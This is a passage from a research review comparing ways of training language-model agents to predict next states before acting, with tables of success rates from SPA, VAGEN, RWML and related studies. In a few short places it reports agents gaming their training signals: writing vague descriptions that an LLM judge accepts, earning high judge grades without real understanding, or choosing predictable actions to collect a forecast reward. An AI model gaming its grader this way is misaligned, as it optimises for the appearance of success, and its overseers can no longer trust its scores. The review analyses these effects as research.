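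*ReflAct* (2025) comes closest to a comparison of formats in text-only models. It varied what Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct writes before each action in household tasks, science experiments and text adventures. Reflecting on the current state in relation to the goal worked better than stating the state, the goal or both. This fits the result for the table of locks, but none of these formats required the model to predict the next state.

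### Does the forecast have to be right?

If writing the next state before acting helps because the model simulates its environment, the accuracy of its predictions should matter. Che, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, tested a related claim about training. They used RL to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to predict what it would observe after an action, then tested it as an agent on the household tasks in ALFWorld. They rewarded one version for matching the true next observation, another for matching an observation from an unrelated step, and a third by coin flip.

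| Training | Forecasts correct | Pass@1 | Pass@64 | Tokens per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 11.5% | 56.2% | 113 |
| True observations | 57.0% | 37.3% | 83.9% | 122 |
| Mismatched observations | 27.3% | 34.6% | 83.2% | 132 |
| Random reward | 52.8% | 30.4% | 87.2% | 150 |

Training on the wrong observations made the model much worse at forecasting but preserved nearly all the gain in task success. All three trained versions wrote longer traces, more often considered several candidate actions, and spent fewer steps in loops. In these tests, the prompt listed the available actions. Without that list, the version trained on true observations had the lowest success rate of the three, at 9.0% compared with 14.5% and 14.3%.

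In one printed example, an agent trained on mismatched observations acts against its own prediction. It is holding an apple that it has to heat. It writes that the microwave won't work and considers the stove, but then tries the microwave and succeeds.

These agents learned to predict before the test and didn't have to write a forecast when they acted, so the experiment doesn't directly explain the results in *VAGEN*. But it shows that training on a prediction task can improve an agent even when the predictions it learns are wrong. A similar control for the formats would train one model to write true forecasts and another to fill the same space with a plausible board from a different game. If both improved equally, the content of the forecast would not explain the gain.

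A forecast format could also help during training and then become unnecessary. *Where Do CoT Training Gains Land in LLM based Agents?* (2026) found that training agents on reasoning traces also improved the actions they chose directly from the prompt, with no trace. Later versions of the agents were also harder to sway with conflicting reasoning. Researchers could test the forecast format by training a model with it and then having the model act without writing the forecast. If the success rate stayed the same, the model would not need to write the next state to act well.

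Shu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking by Doing*, argue that fixed formats eventually hold models back. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to play Sokoban with free reasoning. To discourage wasted moves, they multiplied the reward for success by the share of actions that changed the state:

$$R_{\text{scaled}} = R_{\text{outcome}} \times \frac{N_{\text{eff}}}{N}$$

Training also gradually reduced the number of turns allowed, so the model had to plan more moves before seeing the board again. In the final test, it had to give its whole solution in one turn. It solved 78.6% of puzzles, compared with 49.1% for a version trained from the start to write complete solutions. On larger boards, the gradually trained model solved 52.7% and the other version solved 2.3%.

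The model must have somehow accounted for the effects of its moves to plan this well without seeing the intermediate boards, but it learned to do so without being required to write a forecast. Shu and colleagues didn't train the same model with a fixed format, so their results don't show whether one would have helped or hurt.

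## What does a policy learn when it is first taught to predict next states?

A model that doesn't know what its moves do can only guess when it forecasts their results. In SPA, a method developed by Chen and colleagues, a model learns to describe the board correctly before and after its own moves, and only then trains to win. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct's success rate in Sokoban was 59.8% with SPA, compared with 25.6% with RL alone. In FrozenLake, the rates were 70.9% and 22.1%. But the model was still getting more than half of its predicted Sokoban boards wrong when its forecasts stopped improving, so it had not learned to simulate the game reliably.

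### How SPA works

1. The game program adds coordinates to the board it shows the model, such as "player (2,2), box (3,2), target (4,3)".
2. The model plays. On each turn it writes the current state, a plan, a predicted state and its moves. The program carries out the moves and records the real boards.
3. The researchers replace both of the states the model wrote with the true ones.
4. They fine-tune the model on 1,280 of these corrected examples, going through them five times.
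5. They train the model with PPO, a standard RL algorithm, for 1,000 steps.

Suppose the model is playing the earlier Sokoban example and wrongly predicts that its three moves will put the box on the target:

| Part of the trace | What the model wrote | Training example |
|---|---|---|
| Current state | Player (2,2), box (3,2) | The same |
| Plan and moves | Down, Left, Down | The same |
| Predicted state | Player (4,1), box (4,3) | Player (4,1), box (4,2) |

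The examples come from the model's own games, so they resemble the positions it will reach when RL begins. Other methods need no real environment. Li and colleagues' survey of text world models describes Simia, in which one language model plays the user, the agent and the environment. Simia produced more than 90,000 transitions, but they aren't guaranteed to be correct.

Correcting the states without changing the moves teaches the model the right transitions, but could also teach it to follow a plan that it has just predicted will fail. If a plan leaves the box stuck in a corner, the corrected example shows the box in the corner and then gives the same bad moves as the answer. RL can discourage this later, because games lost this way earn no reward for winning.

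### Exploration collapse

Chen and colleagues designed SPA to fix a problem they call exploration collapse: in environments with unfamiliar states, RL makes Pass@k fall even as Pass@1 edges up. If $p_i$ is the model's chance of solving puzzle $i$ in one attempt, and there are $N$ puzzles, then

$$\text{Pass@}k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[1-(1-p_i)^k\right]$$

If a model solves each of two puzzles 20% of the time, its Pass@1 on the pair is 20% and its Pass@8 is 83%. If training then raises its success rate on one puzzle to 60% and lowers it on the other to zero, Pass@1 rises to 30% but Pass@8 falls to 50%.

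Similarly, plain RL raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's Pass@1 in Sokoban from 16.3% to 25.6% but lowered its Pass@8 from 47.3% to 34.0%. If both scores come from the same eight attempts per puzzle, the model solved fewer puzzles at least once after RL, but its average on those puzzles rose from about 2.8 successes in eight attempts to 6.0.

The collapse depends on the game and the model. Pass@8 fell for all four models in FrozenLake, but in Sokoban it fell clearly only for this model. It hardly changed for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and rose for the two other small models. In one Sokoban run, Pass@k rose for the first 400 steps of RL and fell only after that.

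Chen and colleagues attribute the collapse to weak grounding, meaning that the model poorly understands the states and how its actions change them. They report no such decline in environments closer to the model's original training data. But Pass@k can also fall in ordinary mathematics, where there is no environment to understand. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue et al., 2025) found that models trained with RL beat their base models when each had one attempt, but the base models did better when each had many.

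Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, proposes that the decline comes from luck in sampling. On a borderline problem, the model samples the right approach so rarely that RL may commit it to a wrong one before the right one has succeeded. For example, if the right approach has a 2% chance of appearing in each attempt, eight attempts will all miss it 85% of the time. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) instead treats the decline as a normal result of training for too long. In its experiments, RL made some previously unsolvable problems solvable, but as training continued, the model lost the ability to solve a larger number of others.

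These explanations are compatible with Chen and colleagues' account. A model that understands the board will reach correct solutions more often, which gives RL more of them to reinforce. So SPA could prevent the collapse even if weak grounding is only part of its cause.

RL can also increase the number of tasks an agent solves. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer questions with a search tool. On 100 questions where the second search depends on the result of the first, the original model answered 77 correctly at least once in 64 attempts. It answered 81 after RL, but only 73 after fine-tuning on expert examples. These differences are small, but they fit the idea that RL causes less trouble in a familiar environment, since search queries and encyclopedia paragraphs resemble what a language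 model has read much more than Sokoban grids do.

### How much of the gain comes from coordinates?

SPA adds coordinates to the prompt and fine-tuning on true states to plain RL. Chen and colleagues also trained models with the coordinates but without the fine-tuning. They call this "State Estimation RL", although the model can copy the coordinates from its prompt instead of estimating them. Each cell in the table gives Pass@1 and then Pass@8, in percent.

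| Game and model | Before training | Plain RL | RL with coordinates | SPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Sokoban** | | | | |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 5.5 / 25.8 | 16.9 / 35.9 | 20.4 / 38.7 | 36.7 / 45.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 16.3 / 47.3 | 25.6 / 34.0 | 52.7 / 53.9 | 59.8 / 69.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 12.5 / 35.9 | 31.4 / 35.5 | 26.2 / 27.7 | 49.7 / 58.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 8.3 / 33.2 | 21.2 / 39.8 | 31.6 / 44.1 | 53.0 / 68.0 |
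| **FrozenLake** | | | | |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 8.1 / 32.8 | 22.8 / 30.1 | 24.2 / 26.6 | 46.9 / 65.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 17.2 / 49.2 | 22.1 / 30.7 | 27.6 / 34.8 | 70.9 / 75.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 6.9 / 26.9 | 7.6 / 16.0 | 24.7 / 35.5 | 41.3 / 46.1 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 10.2 / 41.0 | 10.8 / 24.6 | 19.3 / 29.7 | 64.8 / 71.1 |

SPA raises Qwen2.5-1.5B's Pass@1 in Sokoban by 34.2 points. Coordinates account for 27.1 of those points, and fine-tuning on states adds the other 7.1. The test probably had 256 puzzles, since most of the reported rates are multiples of 1/256, and a seven-point gap on a test of that size could be chance.

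The gain in Pass@8 is clearer. With coordinates alone, the model's Pass@8 was barely higher than its Pass@1 because it had settled on one solution, or one mistake, for nearly every puzzle. With SPA, its Pass@8 was 15.6 points higher.

The reverse is true in FrozenLake, where coordinates account for just 5.5 of the 48.8 points and fine-tuning on states accounts for the rest. One possible reason is that the model can't learn how the ice behaves from coordinates alone. The prompt doesn't give the chance of slipping, and it describes the task as "Forbid the whole and go to the target", apparently meaning that the player should avoid the hole. The corrected examples do show what happens after each move.

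The researchers found the same contrast when they repeated the experiment on this model with GRPO, another RL algorithm. Fine-tuning on states raised Pass@1 from 40.5% to 42.2% in Sokoban and from 31.3% to 74.1% in FrozenLake. Plain RL scored zero in both games, so coordinates were enough to raise the score above zero.

But Qwen2.5-1.5B gained an unusual amount from coordinates in Sokoban. Qwen2.5-3B did worse with coordinates than with plain RL (26.2% compared with 31.4%), and adding SPA raised its score to 49.7%. For the other two models, adding SPA to the coordinates also helped far more than adding coordinates to plain RL. The four models together therefore give stronger evidence that training on states helps in Sokoban than Qwen2.5-1.5B does alone.

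The researchers also tested a 4×4 Sudoku with six blanks to fill. Plain RL had little success with any model, while SPA reached between 18.2% and 81.3%, depending on the model. Another baseline, the training method from *VAGEN*, did better than plain RL but worse than SPA in both Sokoban and FrozenLake.

Chen and colleagues point out that their small models can beat the much larger gpt-oss-20b, which had no training on these games. In Sokoban, Qwen2.5-1.5B solves 59.8% of the puzzles on a single attempt, compared with 45.8% for gpt-oss-20b, or 55.1% when gpt-oss-20b also gets coordinates. With eight attempts, though, gpt-oss-20b solves at least 84% and Qwen2.5-1.5B solves 69.5%.

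### Which parts of the fine-tuning matter?

The researchers varied the fine-tuning stage for Qwen2.5-1.5B in Sokoban. RL followed in every case, and all but the first row used coordinates.

| Fine-tuning before RL | Pass@1 | Pass@8 |
|---|---|---|
| None, and no coordinates | 25.6% | 34.0% |
| None | 52.7% | 53.9% |
| True states, one pass through the data | 29.2% | 52.7% |
| True states, five passes | 59.8% | 69.5% |
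| The model's own states, uncorrected | 39.2% | 44.2% |
| Random moves with true states, one pass | 0.14% | 0.39% |
| Random moves with true states, five passes | 20.2% | 50.0% |

**Masked states.** In a test that isn't in the table, the researchers replaced the states in every example with a placeholder and excluded it from the training loss. The model could still learn the format, plans and moves, but fine-tuning on these examples no longer improved the results of RL. This is good evidence that practice with the rest of the trace doesn't explain SPA's gain. However, the placeholder may itself have done some harm, because the model learned from traces with a gap where it would later have to write a state.

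When the researchers fine-tuned the model on examples of its own states without correcting the mistakes, its Pass@1 after RL was 13.5 points lower than with no fine-tuning, so correct states matter in this experiment. This seems to conflict with the experiment by Che and colleagues, in which agents trained to predict observations from unrelated steps kept nearly all of the gain in task success.

Che and colleagues' agents, however, didn't have to write a forecast when they acted. A model trained with SPA writes both states on every turn, just before its moves, so any errors it has learned will be in its context when it chooses those moves. Wrong predictions may therefore do a lot of harm in the reasoning that leads to an action, even if they do little in a separate exercise.

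The researchers ran RL with random coordinates in the prompt, drawing new ones at each step. Both scores stayed low throughout training. The model could have ignored the false coordinates and read the board, as it has to in plain RL, but it evidently didn't learn to. So it relies on coordinates when it has them. The test doesn't show whether the format would help without coordinates, because false coordinates are worse than none.

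In this version, a program chose moves at random and wrote the same plan every time, "I will push the box to the target." The states were still correct, but the results were far worse. Chen and colleagues conclude that the examples need to come from a policy with some competence at the task. But the model also learned to write a plan unrelated to its moves, which may have contributed to the worse results.

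**Plan and prediction.** A plan might already contain everything useful in a forecast. To check this, the researchers compared three versions without coordinates:

| Parts of the trace | Fine-tuned on states? | Pass@1 | Pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | No | 25.6% | 34.0% |
| Prediction | Yes | 28.9% | 37.3% |
| Plan and prediction | Yes | 36.3% | 40.6% |

The paper attributes the difference between the first row and the last to prediction. But the first model is the plain RL baseline, which also lacks the fine-tuning stage, so part of the 10.7-point gain could come from the extra training. The last two rows are the fairest comparison in the table because they differ only in the plan, but they measure the value of planning. To isolate the effect of prediction, we would need a model fine-tuned on its own plans and moves without any states. The masked version is close to this, but it used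 coordinates.

Fine-tuning for only one pass through the corrected examples led to much worse performance than using coordinates alone. After one pass and RL, the model's responses averaged 65 tokens, compared with 160 to 175 after two to five passes. A trace with two full boards, a plan and a list of moves would probably need well over 65 tokens, so the one-pass model may have largely stopped writing the required states. From the second pass on, response length stayed about the same while results continued to improve, so longer responses can't explain all of the benefit of more passes. The model also became more efficient, with its average game shortening from 8.47 moves after one pass to 6.44 after five.

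### Play improves after the forecasts stop improving

Learning to predict next states made the models worse players at first, and the benefit appeared only after RL. With the same kind of prompt, Qwen2.5-1.5B solved 15.7% of Sokoban puzzles before fine-tuning and 8.3% after. All four models got worse at Sokoban, and three got worse at FrozenLake. This makes sense because nothing in the fine-tuning rewards good moves.

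During RL, the researchers tracked how often the predicted board matched the real one:

| Stage of training | Predictions correct | Success in training games |
|---|---|---|
| Right after fine-tuning | 31.9% | 12.9% |
| RL step 100 | 44.4% | Not reported |
| RL steps 301–500 (average) | 46.6% | 30.8% |

The forecasts improved mostly in the first 100 steps and then levelled off. The success rate kept rising, to 59.8% in the final test. That test isn't exactly comparable with the training games, but a large part of the improvement in play seems to have come after the forecasts levelled off.

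Some of the rise in accuracy may reflect more predictable play, as with any on-policy measure. But 46.6% is probably much better than copying the current board would achieve, because a copy is right only when none of the turn's moves has any effect, and 77% of the final model's moves had one. A turn can also contain several moves. If a typical turn had three, as in the sample trace, the model would need to predict each move's effect correctly about 78% of the time to get 46.6% of the final boards right.

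Even so, a policy that often predicts the wrong board just before it acts can't be using those predictions as a dependable check of its plan. This fits Chen and colleagues' view that SPA doesn't produce a standalone simulator. However, the average accuracy includes turns from lost games. If the predictions were nearly always right in games the model won and nearly always wrong in games it lost, they could still be guiding its good moves. The researchers don't report accuracy separately for won and lost games.

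They do report how the models explored. Let $\mathcal{U}$ be the set of different states that a policy reaches over many attempts, and $\mathcal{U}^+$ the states that lie on at least one successful path. The share of useful states is

$$\rho = \frac{|\mathcal{U}^+|}{|\mathcal{U}|}$$

| Game | Training | States visited | Share on a successful path | Number on a successful path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
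| Sokoban | Plain RL | 40 | 12.5% | 5 |
| Sokoban | SPA | 25 | 48.0% | 12 |
| FrozenLake | Plain RL | 32 | 28.1% | 9 |
| FrozenLake | SPA | 23 | 78.3% | 18 |

The last column follows from the two before it. SPA's models visited fewer states overall but about twice as many that led to success. Their sequences of moves also differed more from one attempt to the next. We would expect these results if the fine-tuning taught the models something about transitions, because a policy that can predict what its moves do can avoid wasting attempts on pointless moves.

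We would also expect this if the models had become better players for some other reason, because every additional win adds states to the successful paths. Each comparison has only a few dozen states, so a handful of wins could change the shares a lot.

### Learning states without writing them

Chen and colleagues didn't examine their models' activations, so we don't know whether fine-tuning improved how the models represent the board internally. Gupta, Leslie and colleagues studied this directly with Rubik's Cubes in *Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance* (2025). They trained small networks from scratch on the usual 3×3×3 cube and the simpler 2×2×2 version. A network receives a scrambled cube and writes a list of moves, but never writes what the cube looks like after each move.

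The researchers first trained some of the networks to predict the colour of every square after each move in a random sequence. These networks made their predictions through extra output layers, which the researchers removed afterwards. The researchers then trained all the networks on optimal solutions, and finally with RL, which rewarded them for solving the cube.

Linear probes recovered the current cube more accurately from networks trained with the extra stage than from networks trained without it. When the researchers edited the activations to represent a different cube, the networks with the extra stage were more likely to choose a good move for that cube, so their choices depended more on the internal state. After RL, they also solved more cubes, especially from difficult scrambles. Networks that learned states and moves together in one stage had similar advantages. These results are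 averages over five runs.

Teaching a model to predict states can therefore improve its play even if it never writes a forecast. SPA may work partly in the same way, if the written states serve mainly to train the network. This would help explain how success could keep rising while the forecasts stayed mediocre.

Gupta and colleagues also trained 41 networks for each cube with different amounts of state prediction. The more accurately a probe could read the cube's state from a network before RL, the more that network tended to gain from RL. The correlation was 0.80 for the small cube and 0.35 for the large one. Excluding the networks whose states were hardest to read raised these to 0.94 and 0.84. But networks with more accurate states had usually had more training, so accuracy itself may not have caused the gains. State prediction also had diminishing returns. When the total amount of training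 data was fixed and training was long, networks did best when only about an eighth of the data was used for state prediction.

Random moves were good training data for the cube networks, although they were very harmful in SPA. This is probably because the cube networks used random moves only to learn what moves do, and learned which moves to choose from optimal solutions. SPA's examples include the moves as answers, so a model trained on random games may also learn to play randomly.

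### Does the training carry over to other games?

Training a model on Sokoban with SPA did not improve its performance on FrozenLake, even though both games involve moving around a small grid. Chen and colleagues found that the Sokoban-trained model solved 15.9% of FrozenLake puzzles on the first attempt, compared with 17.2% before any training. Its Pass@8 was 49.2% in both cases. These results are evidence against SPA teaching general habits of simulation, which should have helped the model in other games.

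The training carried over better within a game. The researchers fine-tuned a model on the states of a 4×4 FrozenLake, then trained it with RL on a 6×6 one. It did better than every baseline that had not been fine-tuned on states, but not as well as a model fine-tuned on 6×6 states. In Sokoban, they tested a model trained on a 6×6 board with one box on 10×10 boards with two. It solved 3.1% of the puzzles in eight attempts, compared with 0.8% for a model trained directly on the harder version. On a test of 256 puzzles, that would be about eight puzzles compared with two.

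SPA also helped in a less artificial setting, the household tasks of ALFWorld, where Qwen2.5-0.5B reached 52.1%, compared with 30.4% for the baseline. The researchers chose their smallest model for this test because the 1.5-billion-parameter one quickly approached its maximum score. They also trained no model with more than 3 billion parameters, so it is unclear how much SPA would help larger models, which may already know most of what they would learn from it.

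Chen and colleagues report one score for each setting, without saying how much it varies between runs. In one check on FrozenLake, 10 of 12 models that had learned from states beat the plain baseline, so the overall benefit in that game probably isn't due to chance. Smaller differences, such as that between the versions with and without a plan, are much less certain. Training the 1.5-billion-parameter model takes about 12 hours on one GPU, so repeating the main comparisons wouldn't take much compute. Single runs are common in this area. *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026), which also compares RL methods on 6×6 Sokoban, has one run per method too.

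SPA also depends on a program with access to the true state. For a board game, the program can print the whole position before and after every move. A website may have no complete state to write into the examples, and writing two full states per turn would also be impractical. Li and colleagues note that a web page can take up thousands of tokens while a typical action changes only a few elements, which is why many world models for the web predict just the changes. A version of SPA for web agents would probably have to do the same, and it could correct predictions only about changes that appear on the page.

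## Which training signal for next-state prediction helps most?

Before any RL, SPA fine-tunes a model to write complete next states. Other methods change what the model predicts, when it learns to predict, or what counts as a correct prediction. No study has compared all these options on the same model and tasks. Training a model to predict real next states before policy training has the most support so far. Critiquing wrong predictions and rewarding correct ones during play haven't clearly done better. It is less certain that the agents improved because they learned how their environments change.

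### What should the model predict?

A single click can change a screen in many ways, and most of them don't matter for the task. Yu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Dyna-Think*, therefore compared three prediction targets. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1, after GPT-4o had cut everything from the traces except the reasoning behind the action, the action itself and forecasts related to it. The resulting agent then attempted tasks in OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday jobs in desktop applications, where it read each screen as text. The researchers recorded 116 sessions and trained the agent to predict one of these:

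- **Next state:** the text of the next screen.
- **State change:** only the relevant changes that the action caused.
- **Critique:** a comment by GPT-4o, which compares the forecast in the agent's reasoning with the real next screen. The agent learns to write the comment as part of its own reasoning.

In one example, the agent expects to copy a file into a folder called dir1, and the critique suggests checking that dir1 exists.

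Every version then trained on the same 35 successful sessions, and the baseline trained only on those. The table gives success rates, with three attempts at each of the 174 OSWorld tasks. WindowsAgentArena is a similar benchmark for Windows, and none of the agents trained on it.

| Prediction target | OSWorld, average | OSWorld, at least one success in three | WindowsAgentArena, average |
|---|---|---|---|
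| None (baseline) | 23.2% | 38.5% | 28.4% |
| Next state | 25.9% | 43.1% | 34.9% |
| State change | 23.2% | 38.5% | Not reported |
| Critique | 26.6% | 44.3% | 32.8% |

Critiques did best on OSWorld, but their lead over next states was about one task in 174, less than the variation between runs. Next states did better on Windows and slightly better, by 19.0% to 17.6%, on the two OSWorld applications kept out of training.

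Critiques also give the agent help from a stronger model. GPT-4o writes them with access to the action's result, and it can suggest a different action. The agent may benefit more from this advice than from the correction to its prediction. Next states come directly from the computer, so they don't require a stronger model.

Training on state changes didn't help, even though the changes came from the same sessions. This suggests that extra training on those sessions isn't the only reason the other versions improved. This result doesn't show that state changes are a bad target in general, since a description of a change can leave out something the agent needs.

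Yu and colleagues also had GPT-4o judge the forecasts in the agents' reasoning. Accuracy was 38.9% before the two training stages, 46.6% after training on successful sessions alone, and 55.7% with critiques. GPT-4o also wrote the critiques, so the agent may have learned to write forecasts in a way that GPT-4o marks as correct. The researchers don't report this accuracy for the version that predicted next states.

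They then added 703 sessions to the critique training. The agent solved more tasks at least once in three attempts, but its average success rate hardly rose. It had learned to solve some new tasks, but not reliably.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, made a related comparison between predicting an outcome and explaining it. Their method starts with expert demonstrations. At each step of a demonstration, the researchers also try several actions that the expert didn't take and record what happens, such as the error message that follows an invalid date on a booking site. They use these outcomes in two ways:

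- **Implicit world modelling:** the model learns to predict the result of each action, then learns to copy the expert's actions.
- **Self-reflection:** the model sees the results of the expert's action and the alternatives, and writes an explanation of why the expert's action is better. It then learns to produce the explanation and the action from the current state alone.

The baseline was imitation learning, in which the model only learns to copy the expert. The researchers tested three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on eight benchmarks, including household tasks, online shopping and customer service. Self-reflection and prediction both beat imitation learning in all 24 combinations of model and benchmark. Self-reflection did better in 13, prediction in nine, and they tied in two.

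Whether prediction or self-reflection helped more depended on the task. In the shopping benchmark WebShop, prediction raised the success rate of Llama 3.2 3B from 41.8% to 60.2%, and self-reflection raised it to 52.7%. In TravelPlanner, where an agent has to fit flights, meals and hotels into a budget, self-reflection added 13 to 15 percentage points and prediction added 6 to 9. A typical prediction in TravelPlanner is that a $474 flight will leave $1,226 of a $1,700 budget. This is easy to work out, but it doesn't show whether the flight fits a good plan.

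Many of the alternative actions were random. In ALFWorld's household tasks, Zhang and colleagues picked eight per step at random from the list of available actions. Random moves did great harm in SPA, but here the model learns only what the actions do, not to choose them. Prediction training worked better with more alternatives per step.

Prediction targets don't have to describe the whole next state. For WebShop, the targets were short summaries of the next page. In a search task, predicting whole documents worked poorly because much of the text was barely related to the query, so the model predicted summaries there too. Leaving out unpredictable details seems sensible, as long as the target keeps what the agent needs to know.

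### What counts as a correct prediction?

In Early Experience, the model learns to reproduce the recorded outcome token by token. The training loss is

$$L = -\sum \log p_\theta(s' \mid s, a)$$

where $s'$ is the recorded outcome and $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. If the record reads "You put the mug on the desk", the loss penalises "The mug is now on the desk", even though both describe the same state.

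*Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) introduces a method, RWML, that rewards predictions for being close in meaning. The model reads the history and a given action, reasons, and writes the next state $\hat{s}'$. An embedding model $E$ then turns the prediction and the real outcome into vectors, which point in similar directions if the texts have similar meanings. The reward is

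$$r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } 1-\cos\big(E(\hat{s}'),E(s')\big) < \tau_d \\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $\tau_d$ is the largest distance that counts as a match. The transitions come from the model's own attempts at the tasks. The researchers discard most of the transitions that are easy to predict, so that training concentrates on the harder ones. The method uses no expert actions and no information about whether an attempt succeeded.

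They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on ALFWorld and Qwen3-8B on $\tau^2$-Bench, where an agent helps simulated customers by talking to them and using software tools. The table shows the agents' success rates before any training on the tasks themselves.

| Prediction training | ALFWorld | $\tau^2$-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.0% | 31.9% |
| Exact text (SFT) | 2.8% | 27.9% |
| Grade from 0 to 1 by a language model | 3.6% | 33.7% |
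| Yes-or-no verdict by a language model | 14.5% | 31.3% |
| RWML's reward | 32.6% | 38.8% |

RWML did best on both benchmarks, and training on exact text made the agents worse. However, the exact-text version also learned to answer without reasoning, because the recordings contained no reasoning for it to copy. Some of the damage may therefore come from the lost reasoning rather than from the exact-text signal.

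On $\tau^2$-Bench, too, the reward was only partly based on closeness in meaning. The researchers scored tool responses by how much of their wording matched, because two responses can differ in an important field and still have almost the same vector. With closeness in meaning alone, the success rate was 34.7%, so more than half of the gain on this benchmark depended on matching words.

RWML raised the share of predictions that contained everything needed for the task from 11% to 67% in ALFWorld and from 13% to 61% in $\tau^2$-Bench. Two people judged the predictions without knowing which model had written each one.

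A prediction can still be close in meaning to the real state but wrong about what matters for the task. In one published example, the agent has to find a knife and considers going to a countertop. The trained model predicts that the countertop holds a knife, a spoon, a bowl, a bottle and a fork. The real countertop has a spoon, two forks, some bottles and two butter knives, which ALFWorld doesn't count as knives. The prediction is a reasonable guess about kitchens in general. It may help an agent decide where to search first, but it would mislead a planner that relied on it.

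Language-model judges have a different weakness, because a model can learn to get high grades from them without predicting well. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* reports that its judge sometimes gave high grades to predictions that showed no real understanding of the environment. Qwen's researchers had to deal with similar behaviour when they trained their agent on predictions.

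*VAGEN* ran into this problem while training agents that see images. On every turn, its agents describe the current state and predict the next one. In the full version of the method, a judge compares both texts with the true state, and correct descriptions earn extra reward. This version also estimates how much each turn helped before dividing the credit among that turn's tokens, so a good description on one turn is less likely to get credit for a good move on another.

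Together, these changes raised the overall score from 0.76 to 0.82. But some agents learned to write generic descriptions that the judge accepted. A sentence such as "the box is near the player and the target is close by" would fit many Sokoban boards and gives little information about any one of them. The higher score therefore isn't good evidence that the agents' forecasts became more useful.

### Before policy training or during it?

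Early Experience and RWML teach prediction before the agent trains on task rewards. Zhang and colleagues tested whether the benefit survives RL by continuing to train their agents with GRPO, using the same settings each time. These are the success rates for Qwen2.5-7B:

| Training before RL | ALFWorld before RL | ALFWorld after RL | WebShop before RL | WebShop after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.8% | 77.6% | 0.8% | 64.8% |
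| Expert actions | 78.1% | 91.4% | 51.6% | 84.4% |
| Predictions, then expert actions | 82.8% | 96.9% | 56.2% | 91.4% |
| Self-reflection | 82.0% | 97.7% | 62.2% | 89.8% |

The advantage over imitation learning lasted in both benchmarks, as did RWML's advantage. In ALFWorld, RL on task success reached 81.0% alone and 87.9% after RWML. In $\tau^2$-Bench, the rates were 38.0% and 43.7%.

Exact-text training gave no such advantage in RWML's ALFWorld experiment, where the agent reached 80.4% success after RL. Exact text may work well only when the model also practises acting, which could explain why this result seems to conflict with Early Experience and SPA, which also use exact text. Early Experience teaches the expert's actions before RL begins, and SPA's examples contain the model's own plans and moves. RWML's exact-text agent learned only to predict, and it began RL with a success rate of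 2.8%.

*VAGEN* instead rewards correct descriptions during RL. When Chen and colleagues reimplemented this approach with the same models and games as SPA, it did worse than SPA. This is the most direct comparison between learning to predict before RL and during it, and it favours learning before. But the reimplementation may not have used *VAGEN*'s best configuration. *VAGEN* was also designed for agents that have to work out the state from a picture, while SPA's models could read it in the prompt.

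Another drawback of rewarding correct forecasts during play is that the agent can earn the reward by choosing actions with predictable results. In Sokoban, a player who walks into a wall can forecast the next board perfectly. RWML avoids this by having the model predict the results of recorded actions, which it can't change.

The same issue arises in the method of Li, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *WMLLM*, which makes prediction error part of the policy's reward. Its agent, built on Qwen3-8B, designs molecules with several desired properties. It proposes a molecule, predicts its scores, and then receives the real ones from an evaluation program. This is a looser kind of prediction than writing a next state, since the agent forecasts only a few numbers. The reward for each proposal is

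$$r = 0.8\,s + 0.2\,(1-D)$$

where $s$ is the molecule's overall score and $D$ is the prediction error. Suppose both range from 0 to 1. A molecule that scores 0.80 with a perfect prediction earns 0.84. One that scores 0.84 with an error of 0.3 earns only 0.81, although it is the better molecule.

All versions of the agent could evaluate 3,000 molecules. The table shows the average and standard deviation of the best molecule's score over five runs.

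| Agent | Best molecule |
|---|---|
| No predictions | 4.071 ± 0.106 |
| Has to predict, no RL | 4.329 ± 0.092 |
| Has to predict, RL with the prediction reward | 4.385 ± 0.130 |

Most of the improvement came without training, from asking the agent to predict scores before each evaluation. RL added 0.056, which is less than the variation between runs. Li and colleagues didn't run RL with only the score as the reward, so it is unclear whether the prediction reward contributed anything.

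Prompting for a prediction doesn't always help either. When Qwen2.5-7B proposed molecules in a single step, prompting it to predict their scores lowered its best result slightly, from 3.966 to 3.935.

The researchers also tested their method on ALFWorld, where its success rate was 43.6%, compared with 30.0% without prediction. The version without prediction had neither the written forecasts nor the reward for them, so the gain could come from either or both.

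### Teaching from real outcomes of a plan

A model can also learn to look ahead from examples in which someone has already tried the alternatives. Yu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Dyna-Mind*, built such examples from searches in the real environment:

1. From the current state, one model tries several sequences of actions, up to five steps long in Sokoban and two in ALFWorld.
2. A second model estimates how promising each sequence is.
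3. A language model summarises the sequences, including the states they really led to, and combines them into a single reasoning trace that ends in an action.
4. The agent learns to write this trace from the current state, without running the search.

The researchers compared these traces with ones from DeepSeek-R1, which has to imagine the outcomes. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 200 tasks per game, using only tasks that every source of traces had solved.

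They then used RL to train the agent that had learned from search. In one step of Dyna-GRPO, their version of GRPO, the agent writes its reasoning and plan, the environment carries out the plan, and the agent revises its response after seeing the true next states. The agent then learns to produce the revised response without seeing those states, and to make better revisions. This training alternates with ordinary RL.

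The forecast score in the table is a language model's judgement, from 0 to 1, of how well the states in the agent's plan matched the real ones.

| Training | Sokoban success | Sokoban forecast score | ALFWorld success | ALFWorld forecast score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1's traces | 72.5% | 0.61 | 59.4% | 0.34 |
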